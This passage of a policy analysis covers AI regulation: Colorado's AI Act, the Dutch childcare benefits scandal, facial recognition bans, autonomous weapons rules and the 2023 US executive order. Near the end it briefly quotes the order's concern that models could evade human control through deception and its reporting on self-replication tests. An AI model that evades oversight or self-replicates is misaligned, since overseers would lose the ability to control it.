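In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, claiming that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and attach conditions to some broadband funding.

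Suppose a lender's model correctly predicts that applicants in one group will default more often, because they have lower incomes on average. The model will then reject a larger share of them. If the law demanded equal approval rates, the lender could comply only by adjusting some predictions away from what the evidence supported.

But the Act did not require equal rates, because it defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact. The order left out the word "unlawful" when it quoted the phrase. Under the established law on unequal impact, a company can generally defend a criterion that it needs for a legitimate purpose, and income is plainly relevant to repaying a loan. In hiring, companies can't lawfully even out results by altering test scores by race, which Congress banned in 1991.

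The objection also depends on the uncorrected output being true. At St George's, the biased score misjudged the applicants, and correcting it would have made the ranking more accurate. Still, the concern in the order has some basis. A developer that cannot predict what a court will excuse may adjust its model as a precaution, even if this makes it less accurate. It is unclear how often this would have happened, because the Act never operated. Both sides wanted accurate decisions, and neither argued that the models were too powerful.

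Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Act in federal court. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then confirmed he would not enforce the Act while new legislation was pending. Enterprise DNA reports that the US Justice Department joined the case.

On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, weeks before the old Act would have taken effect. The new law applies when automated technology materially influences a consequential decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes its requirements for transparency, documentation and consumer rights, which begin on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's case delays them. The new law drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*,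 2026), but Colorado's general discrimination laws remain in force.

The governor's doubts, the failed amendments and the first postponement all came before the federal order, so the order was not the only cause of this. The order and the lawsuit probably made it harder to defend a law that was already in trouble.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The most damaging case comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority also pays childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a risk classification model, trained on past cases, to score applications by how likely they were to be incorrect or fraudulent. The model only sorted applications for checking, and an official manually reviewed those with the highest scores.

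One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model gave applicants without it higher risk scores, and that the reviewing officials had no information about why a case had been flagged. The officials formally made each decision, but they could hardly tell whether the score was wrong.

False suspicions were so harmful because, for years, officials followed them by demanding the whole benefit back over small failings, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. Families who had made a minor mistake, or none, received bills for tens of thousands of euros. This happened to tens of thousands of parents, and many lost their homes or fell deep into debt. A parliamentary committee called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned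 the next month.

It is hard to say how much of this the model caused. Officials had pursued some families through investigations of childcare agencies, and the model played little part in those investigations. The committee also blamed ministers, legislators and the administrative courts, which had upheld the policy of full repayment until October 2019. Even a model that never flagged an honest application as faulty would have sent some parents to officials who demanded full repayment over a missing signature.

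The Dutch Data Protection Authority, which enforces privacy law, examined the narrower question of nationality. In July 2020 it found that the tax authority had broken the law by using nationality as a risk indicator and in searches for organised fraud, and by keeping records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities that it no longer needed. It called the processing discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. The tax authority had already removed the nationality indicator in 2018, but it had to delete the unnecessary records. The government set up a compensation scheme for the parents.

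### The SyRI judgment and the rules that followed

A Dutch court had meanwhile considered System Risk Indication (SyRI), another system for finding fraud. SyRI let public bodies combine their records on an area's residents, including data on work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts. It replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. For example, it might flag someone who claimed a single person's benefit at an address where the records suggested two people lived. Officials then restored the names of the people flagged, examined their cases and issued risk reports marking people as worth investigating.

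Several civil rights groups and two citizens sued. On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that preventing welfare fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. Nobody outside the government could check whether a risk report was justified, and the law did not require officials to tell people they were the subject of one. The court also warned that, because officials had used SyRI only in poorer districts, it could reinforce prejudice against poor people and immigrants.

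The government said that SyRI did not use deep learning and only compared existing files. The court could not verify this, but the law would have failed even if the system were simple, because the people affected could not have checked a secret checklist either.

SyRI fits the category of bias and error less neatly than the hiring tools do. Combining so many records would intrude on private life even if every risk report were correct, so accuracy alone would not have satisfied the court. The legislation lacked a way for people to understand and contest the result. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

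Most of the later Dutch measures concern explaining and checking algorithms. The government opened a public register of its algorithms in December 2022, and the Data Protection Authority began coordinating the supervision of algorithms the next month. Parliament had also passed a motion calling for human rights assessments before public bodies use algorithms to make decisions about people. The EU's AI Act lists hiring and welfare eligibility among its high-risk uses of AI.

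None of these measures stops Dutch agencies from using software to look for fraud. A newer law on data-sharing partnerships, which critics call "Super SyRI", took effect in March 2025 and again allows certain public bodies to combine and analyse personal data, with more safeguards.

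## Facial recognition, restricted for its errors and for its power

As with SyRI, people object to facial recognition both for its errors and for what it makes possible when it works. Police might arrest the wrong person because of a false match, or accurate matches might let them find anyone they want.

### Gender Shades

The best-known evidence of error comes from Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, who tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. In two existing sets of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so a program could score well while failing on everyone else. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the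 three darkest types as "darker". These are the shares of each group that the programs misclassified:

| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The gap also appeared in portraits of comparable quality. The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, but the South African portraits were about as good and included people of many skin types. On the South African portraits alone, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

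The three programs in this test judged whether a face was male or female, not whose face it was. These are different tasks, and a program can be bad at one and good at the other. Public debate often ignored the difference. For example, a World Economic Forum article (2019) connected research on how Amazon's software judged the gender of darker-skinned people with fears of unjust arrests.

### False matches and a wrongful arrest

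In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran 189 recognition algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. A recognition algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the pair counts as a match. A false positive occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a false negative occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it.

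False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter. NIST's summary, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019), reports that false positives were more common for African American women in searches of an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots. But the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, and for some of them Grother and colleagues could not detect any gap in false positives.

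Small error rates matter because a police search compares one face with a whole database. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives an example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the database. The algorithm falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never matches a woman with a man. If police search for a woman who isn't in the database, the expected number of false matches is 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2, so almost one search in five produces a false match. For a man who isn't in the database, it is 80,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.008, or fewer than one search in 100.

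In many police searches, the software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, without applying a threshold, and an officer chooses among them. If the suspect is not in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else, however good the algorithm is.

In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. A facial recognition search using a blurry image from the shop's security camera had returned an old driving licence photograph of him. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. Police held him for about 30 hours because the software had made an error and people had treated a resemblance as evidence.

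### Accuracy since 2019

Facial recognition was already accurate under good conditions when these disputes began. In September 2019, NIST reported that, with good portraits, the best algorithms failed to put the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches among 12 million people. Performance with poor images has since improved. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that an algorithm ranked 11th in a March 2025 test put the right person first in 99.93% of searches of 1.6 million mugshots using low-quality webcam images.

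Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gave a demonstration in June 2026 using photographs of himself. He placed a 2004 portrait among photographs of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked his portrait first, with a high score, when the search image was a full side view from 2014 or a photograph taken 17 years after the portrait. Face recognition still fails mostly on very poor images, faces that have aged for many years, children and injuries. Identical twins still cause false matches.

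In its December 2025 update, NIST describes the leading algorithms as very accurate but finds that their error rates generally still differ between demographic groups. With one algorithm, false matches were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. Only a small part of that difference arose because the test database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women. With another algorithm, no group had more than three times the false match rate of Eastern European women. A police force can therefore avoid most of the problem that Grother and colleagues found in 2019 by choosing its software carefully.

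Wrongful arrests have continued too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States as of March 2026. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The true number is probably higher, since people may not learn that software led police to them.

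### The objection to recognition that works

In their 2018 essay *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger called for a ban on the technology. They listed unequal effects on minorities among its harms, but also "the relentless, perfect enforcement of law", which is an objection to a system that makes no mistakes.

Hartzog and Selinger argue that faces are special because people cannot easily hide or change them, and a camera can record them from a distance without the person knowing. Governments already hold databases of names and faces, such as driving licence records, and cities are full of cameras. Software that connects the two would let officials learn who attended a protest, a clinic or a place of worship without sending anyone to follow them. Hartzog and Selinger add that people behave differently when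 they suspect that someone is watching, so the harm begins before any official misuses the records.

Errors limit this kind of surveillance because they take up police time. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces a day at a railway station and wrongly flag one in 1,000. Officers would have 100 false alerts to handle each day, and would probably use the system only on special occasions. If the rate fell to one in a million, they would get a false alert about every ten days, and the city could leave the system running at every station.

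Supporters of police use can reply that the same improvement helps officers find missing children and violent criminals, and that a legislature could allow those uses and forbid others. Hartzog and Selinger doubt that such limits would last once the cameras and databases were in place. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether governments would keep to the limits than about the software.

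### San Francisco's ordinance

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major US city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. Supporters of the ban objected to both the technology's errors and its power. *San Francisco bans facial recognition use by police and govt* (2019) quotes the ordinance's main sponsor, Aaron Peskin, who said that identifying people with cameras and software was "not ready for prime time", which is an argument for waiting until it improves. In the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019), Matt Cagle, a civil liberties lawyer who helped draft the ordinance, pointed instead to China's use of the technology to track and control people. EFF, a digital rights group, objected to the errors affecting women and people of colour, but also warned that police could track people in real time even if developers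 fixed those errors.

The ordinance, in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), gives both reasons in one sentence, stating that facial recognition will "exacerbate racial injustice" and "threaten our ability to live free of continuous government monitoring". Racial injustice could refer to false matches, but another of its findings is that governments have historically used surveillance to intimidate and oppress particular groups, which accurate recognition would make easier.

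The ban covers any automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify a person by their face. City departments may not obtain or use such technology, or information from it, but a department that receives the information by accident does not violate the ban if it did not ask for the information and logs it. Federally regulated parts of the airport and port are exempt. The ordinance lets departments use other surveillance equipment, such as licence plate readers, if the board first approves a policy. Fortune (2019) noted that companies and private individuals could still use facial recognition.

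### The EU ban on live identification by police

The EU's AI Act contains a narrower ban, which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. Biometric identification includes recognizing people by their faces or by other bodily features, such as the way they walk. "Remote" means that the system identifies people at a distance, typically without their active involvement, so the ban does not cover electronic passport gates. "Real-time" means that it captures and identifies people without significant delay.

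A member state may pass a law that allows police to use such systems where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years

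Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They need approval from a court or an independent authority, with limits on time and place. In an emergency they may begin without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours, and if the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

Recital 32, part of the Act's introductory explanation, justifies the ban by both the technology's power and its errors. It states that live identification can affect the private lives of much of the population, "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from assembling. It adds that technical inaccuracies can produce discriminatory results, and that officers have little opportunity to check a match before they act on it.

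### What better accuracy would change

If facial recognition became perfectly accurate and fair, San Francisco's ban would still apply. Peskin's stated reason for the ban would disappear, but Cagle's would become stronger. The EU ban would also still apply, because even a flawless system would create a feeling of constant surveillance.

San Francisco's ban fits poorly with the other part of the counterfactual test because it treats crude and excellent software alike. It was so broad that it covered city-issued iPhones, which unlock by recognising their owner's face, and the board had to amend it in December 2019. The EU ban comes closer because it singles out the ability to identify people at a distance and without delay, which makes mass tracking possible. But it applies only when police use that ability in public places, and developers may still build and sell the software. Both bans are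 partly capability rules, but they regulate the user rather than the model.

Virginia wrote separate rules for the errors and the power of facial recognition. In 2021 it barred local police from using the technology unless the legislature specifically allowed it. A 2022 law gave that permission, provided that the algorithm had a true positive rate of at least 98% in a NIST test and showed minimal differences between demographic groups, conditions that better software could meet. The same law banned police from tracking an identified person's movements in public in real time, however accurate the software was.

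The 98% requirement is a weak safeguard against wrongful arrest. It applies to the true positive rate, which measures how often the software finds someone who is in the database, but Williams's arrest began with a false match. The condition on demographic differences might cover false matches, depending on what counts as "minimal".

### What happened to the bans

After San Francisco, cities including Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon, adopted their own bans. Some governments later loosened their bans or let them expire. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, but in July 2022 it allowed police to request searches for suspects in violent crimes. California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023.

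Better accuracy probably made these retreats easier to defend, but it was not the only cause. Supporters of the change in New Orleans mainly cited violent crime, which would have been a reason to use even imperfect software. Virginia's law is better evidence that accuracy mattered, because the legislature wrote a test score into it.

Bans that remained in force did not always stop police from using facial recognition. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked other agencies to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, although the city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. The police chief had paused the alerts that April. The New Orleans case supports Hartzog and Selinger's doubts about limits, at least where a private group could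 supply live alerts that police were not supposed to generate themselves.

Other rules dealt only with errors. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its police would not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match and a witness then picking that person from a photo lineup. The city could keep using the software. Federal regulators had also barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after its system produced thousands of false matches.

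### When the state is the danger

The power argument concerns capability, but it differs from a fear of catastrophe or loss of control. The software works as officials intend, and the harm may build up without any single disaster, as people stop going to meetings or protests where a camera might identify them. The system does not have to be near the frontier of AI, because a program that can only compare faces can cause this harm.

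With facial recognition, the user people fear is often the government itself, so the remedy differs from the export controls on fast computers. Those controls dealt with a danger abroad, and officials decided which buyers to trust. But a government licence does little to protect citizens from that same government, so San Francisco's board restricted the city's own departments, and the EU requires approval from a court or an independent authority.

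Hungary shows why the independence of that authority matters. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law that made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned events. Attending was a minor offence, far less serious than the offences for which the AI Act allows live identification. Critics argued that the law violated the Act, though this depended partly on whether police identified marchers in real time or from recordings. Although police could have fined the wrong person because of a false match, marchers had more reason to fear being identified correctly.

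## Rules on autonomous weapons

Rules on autonomous weapons concern how much a person must decide before a machine uses force. EU rules on police facial recognition address a similar question, and normally require approval from a court or an independent authority before software searches a live crowd for a face. The US Defense Department issued the first national policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. States began discussing the subject under a UN weapons convention in 2014 but have not agreed on a binding rule.

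An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after someone activates it. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that many military drones don't qualify, because a remote operator chooses their targets, and that some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

### What is wrong with autonomous weapons

Critics object to these weapons for different reasons, and each reason supports a different rule.

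Some critics worry about error. A weapon that recognises tanks by their shape and heat might attack a tractor. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Proportionality is probably the hardest of these for software, because it means weighing the civilian deaths an attack may cause against the target's military value, which can change within minutes.

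Better machines would weaken this objection. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, since they don't panic or seek revenge and needn't shoot first to protect themselves. If he is right, concern about error would be a reason to use autonomous weapons.

Other critics think that no machine should decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have this power because they lack morality and mortality. On this view, a machine cannot understand what a person loses by being killed, because it has no conscience and cannot die.

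This objection applies even when the killing is lawful. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer discusses soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not fire, in one case because the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. He was a lawful target, so a perfectly accurate weapon would have shot him. Soldiers also sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd of their own citizens, and a government with obedient machines would not have to worry about such refusals.

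An officer who shells a trench has chosen that trench, but the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to A News. A sceptic can reply that a shell also kills people whom nobody has looked at, and that the commander who activates an autonomous weapon has already decided to use force. The difference between the two weapons is one of degree. An autonomous weapon that searches one field for ten minutes is much closer to a shell than one that searches a whole province for a week, so limiting the search area and time would meet part of the objection without a ban.

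Another worry is about capability. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, told journalists in October 2026 that AI was shortening the time between finding and striking a target, and letting forces attack an unprecedented number of targets each day. He also warned that opaque systems increase the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*.

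Autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict even when they work as designed. If two countries' naval drones are programmed to return fire within a second, a warning shot from one drone could start a battle between the fleets before either government hears about it. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could also spread to armed groups and criminals. Greater accuracy would make these weapons more dangerous.

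### How Directive 3000.09 defines autonomy

The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator." The definition includes weapons whose operator can watch and call off an attack.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. For example, a missile is semi-autonomous if an operator sends it against a particular formation of tanks, but autonomous if it searches for any tank of a certain model, because a model does not count as a specific group.

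A weapon is still semi-autonomous if software finds targets, ranks them and times the shot, as long as an operator selects the target. This leaves a gap, because an officer who hurries through a long list of suggested targets may understand them no better than Dutch officials understood the risk scores for childcare benefits. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition needs updating to treat the whole "kill chain", from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

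The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The phrase dates from 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping it without resolving its ambiguity. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" was flexible and that the right level depended on the weapon and its use. Human judgment could include deciding where and when to activate a weapon, so nobody has to approve each strike.

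The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities, but officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when these capabilities are used.

### The senior review and its exemptions

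Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires three senior officials to approve most of them before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three to approve them again before the military fields them. At the first review, the officials must verify several things, including that:

1. The design allows appropriate levels of human judgment.
2. The weapon will complete attacks within the time and area that commanders intend, or else stop or ask the operator for more input.
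3. The design and planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.
4. The design minimises failures, and there are plans to test it under realistic conditions.
5. Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

At the second review, officials look for evidence from tests and training that the weapon works as planned. A project cannot proceed without approval at both stages, so the approval works like a licence. However, the department is reviewing its own weapons, and its deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

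Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by targeting equipment
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by targeting equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some electronic jammers

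The directive's exemption for defensive weapons can cover a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles. Geiss worries about the speed of such weapons, but here speed is a reason for less review, because a sailor could not approve each shot in time. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines at all. It also applies only to the Defense Department, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes, so it does not cover the CIA, the police or border agencies.

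The directive mainly rests on the argument about error. Its stated aim is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that commanders did not intend to hit. But autonomy triggers the review, so a perfectly accurate weapon would still need it if it chose its own targets. Such a weapon would easily satisfy most of the conditions, and only the requirement for human judgment might be an obstacle. The directive doesn't state whether human judgment matters for its own sake or as a way to prevent mistakes. The exemptions for defensive weapons apply only to those that target equipment, which suggests some unease about machines choosing to attack people. A weapon does not face a stricter review just because it is more powerful.

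### Changes to the directive since 2012

A defence official called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The revision added a flow chart and a working group to help project managers through the review, and Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense he thought it was meant to tell them they could go ahead.

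The revision also removed "human" from "human operator" in the definition that the Federation of American Scientists quoted in 2012. The change has little effect because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The new text also incorporated the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.

A larger change may follow. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the department, now also known as the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update.

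Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies, particularly if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policy, was less worried. He told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum, which does require AI systems to be reliable and controllable.

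Other decisions suggest that the department wants fewer limits. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the department's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The department replied that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Earlier in the year, it had also taken coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

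### The UN talks

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons, and a 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. States banned these lasers for what they would do when they worked properly, so the treaty already provides a precedent for restricting a weapon even if it makes no errors.

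Supporters of a new protocol want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would prohibit those that are unpredictable and those that directly target people. The ban on unpredictable weapons addresses error, since commanders can't keep an attack lawful if they don't know what the weapon will do. The ban on weapons that target people is based on the argument about autonomy, since it would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

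Opponents of a treaty, including the United States and Russia, have argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Both sides agree that this law, which forbids armies to attack civilians with any weapon, applies to autonomous weapons. The United States adds that precise AI systems can reduce civilian deaths, and that a broad ban might prevent that reduction. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about error if the weapons are as precise as their supporters hope, but it doesn't address the objection about autonomy, because no existing treaty expressly requires a person to make each decision to kill.

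The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Supporters of new rules therefore also went to the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In December 2023, the assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons by 152 votes to 4, expressing concern about them and asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A second resolution, in 2024, passed by 166 to 3 and led to consultations in New York the next year. The United States supported both but voted against a further resolution in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states in the assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument. These votes put pressure on governments but do not legally bind them.

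At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, most states supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua reported that Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which drones are widely used, was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night of the talks. Its supporters first dropped the requirement that the result be a protocol. At about 2 a.m. on November 21, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 the reference to prohibitions had been removed and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate". Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text earlier in the talks.

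States have two years to draw up an instrument by consensus, and a group of government experts will recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Its view seems more accurate, because the states that refused to negotiate in 2026 will be able to block a protocol in 2028 too. So far, the talks have not restricted any weapon, and the new mandate does not commit states to any of the arguments against autonomous weapons.

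### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China have reached a narrower understanding. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. This political statement is a voluntary commitment because it has no legal force, inspections or penalties. The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions, so China's agreement was the main new element.

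The statement follows the autonomy argument, at least for this one decision, because it makes no exception for accurate machines. The two presidents may also have been worried about error. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, and an automated system might have treated it as real. The fear of escalation supports the same rule, since a person making the decision can wait for more information or telephone the other side.

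But the statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. Either country may still let AI detect a launch or advise its president, who might have only minutes to question the software's output. In September 2026 the United States proposed a mechanism for it and China to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. The proposal addresses escalation more directly but does not restrict what either country may build.

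## The 2023 US executive order and its computing thresholds

On October 30, 2023, nine months after the Defense Department revised its directive on autonomous weapons, President Biden signed a mostly civilian order on AI in general. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) dealt with dangerously capable models in one section and discrimination in another. The same officials wrote both sections at the same time, so the order is a good place to compare the two kinds of rule.

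### Dangerous models and unfair decisions

The order's term for a dangerously capable model was "dual-use foundation model". This is a model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of the data without people labelling examples. It has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

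- making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The weapons and cyberattack examples are about misuse, and the last is about loss of control. In each case, a more capable model is more dangerous. Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition, so a model that refused to explain how to grow a virus still counted if it was capable of explaining it.

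The section on equity and civil rights contained no such definition, and its instructions depended on how people used a system. The Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when hiring with AI, and the housing department had to publish guidance on avoiding it in tenant screening. The health department had to plan for automated systems in public benefits, including checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human reviewer, which Dutch parents had lacked in the childcare benefits scandal. There was no reason to set a minimum size, because a simple scoring formula can wrongly reject a tenant as easily as a frontier model can.

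The two sections also differed in whom they bound. Most of the civil rights instructions directed agencies to explain or enforce existing laws, whereas the section on powerful models created a new duty for companies. But the civil rights work also produced some binding rules. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) lists a health department regulation that requires health care organisations to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI to support decisions about care.

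The order's definition of red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, covered both concerns. The flaws testers might look for included "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and the potential for misuse.

### What companies had to report

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or intended to. Each company had to report:

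1. its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers
2. who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
3. how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer

Until the government issued guidance on testing, the reports had to include the results of any tests the company had run on four subjects: helping people obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. None of these subjects concerns bias. The order did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that had not run them had no results to report.

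Anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI also had to report its location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, though real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum.

The reporting duty was a capability rule by the counterfactual test, because it would still have applied to a model that was perfectly accurate and fair. The government meant it to cover only the most capable models. But it did not limit what a model could do, and the reporting section did not let officials delay a release.

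### The use of a defence law

The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defence. Biden could therefore impose the reporting duty without a new law from Congress. Senator Ted Cruz objected in a July letter on behalf of Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), calling the requirements "expansive, invasive, and novel" and pointing out that Congress had never expressly enacted them. He also criticised the order's agenda on bias, calling "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase used to justify policing algorithms. The Act plainly allows a president to demand information, but it is less clear that this power should extend to making one industry report permanently on its research.

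The choice of law also affected officials' stated reasons. When the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the duty in September 2024, its explanation in the Federal Register (2024) began with the needs of arms manufacturers. Officials wanted to know whether American companies were building enough of these models and whether the government should "stimulate development". They also wanted to know whether the models could withstand cyberattacks and were reliable enough for military equipment, where an error could kill someone. The department then turned to the possibility that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons.

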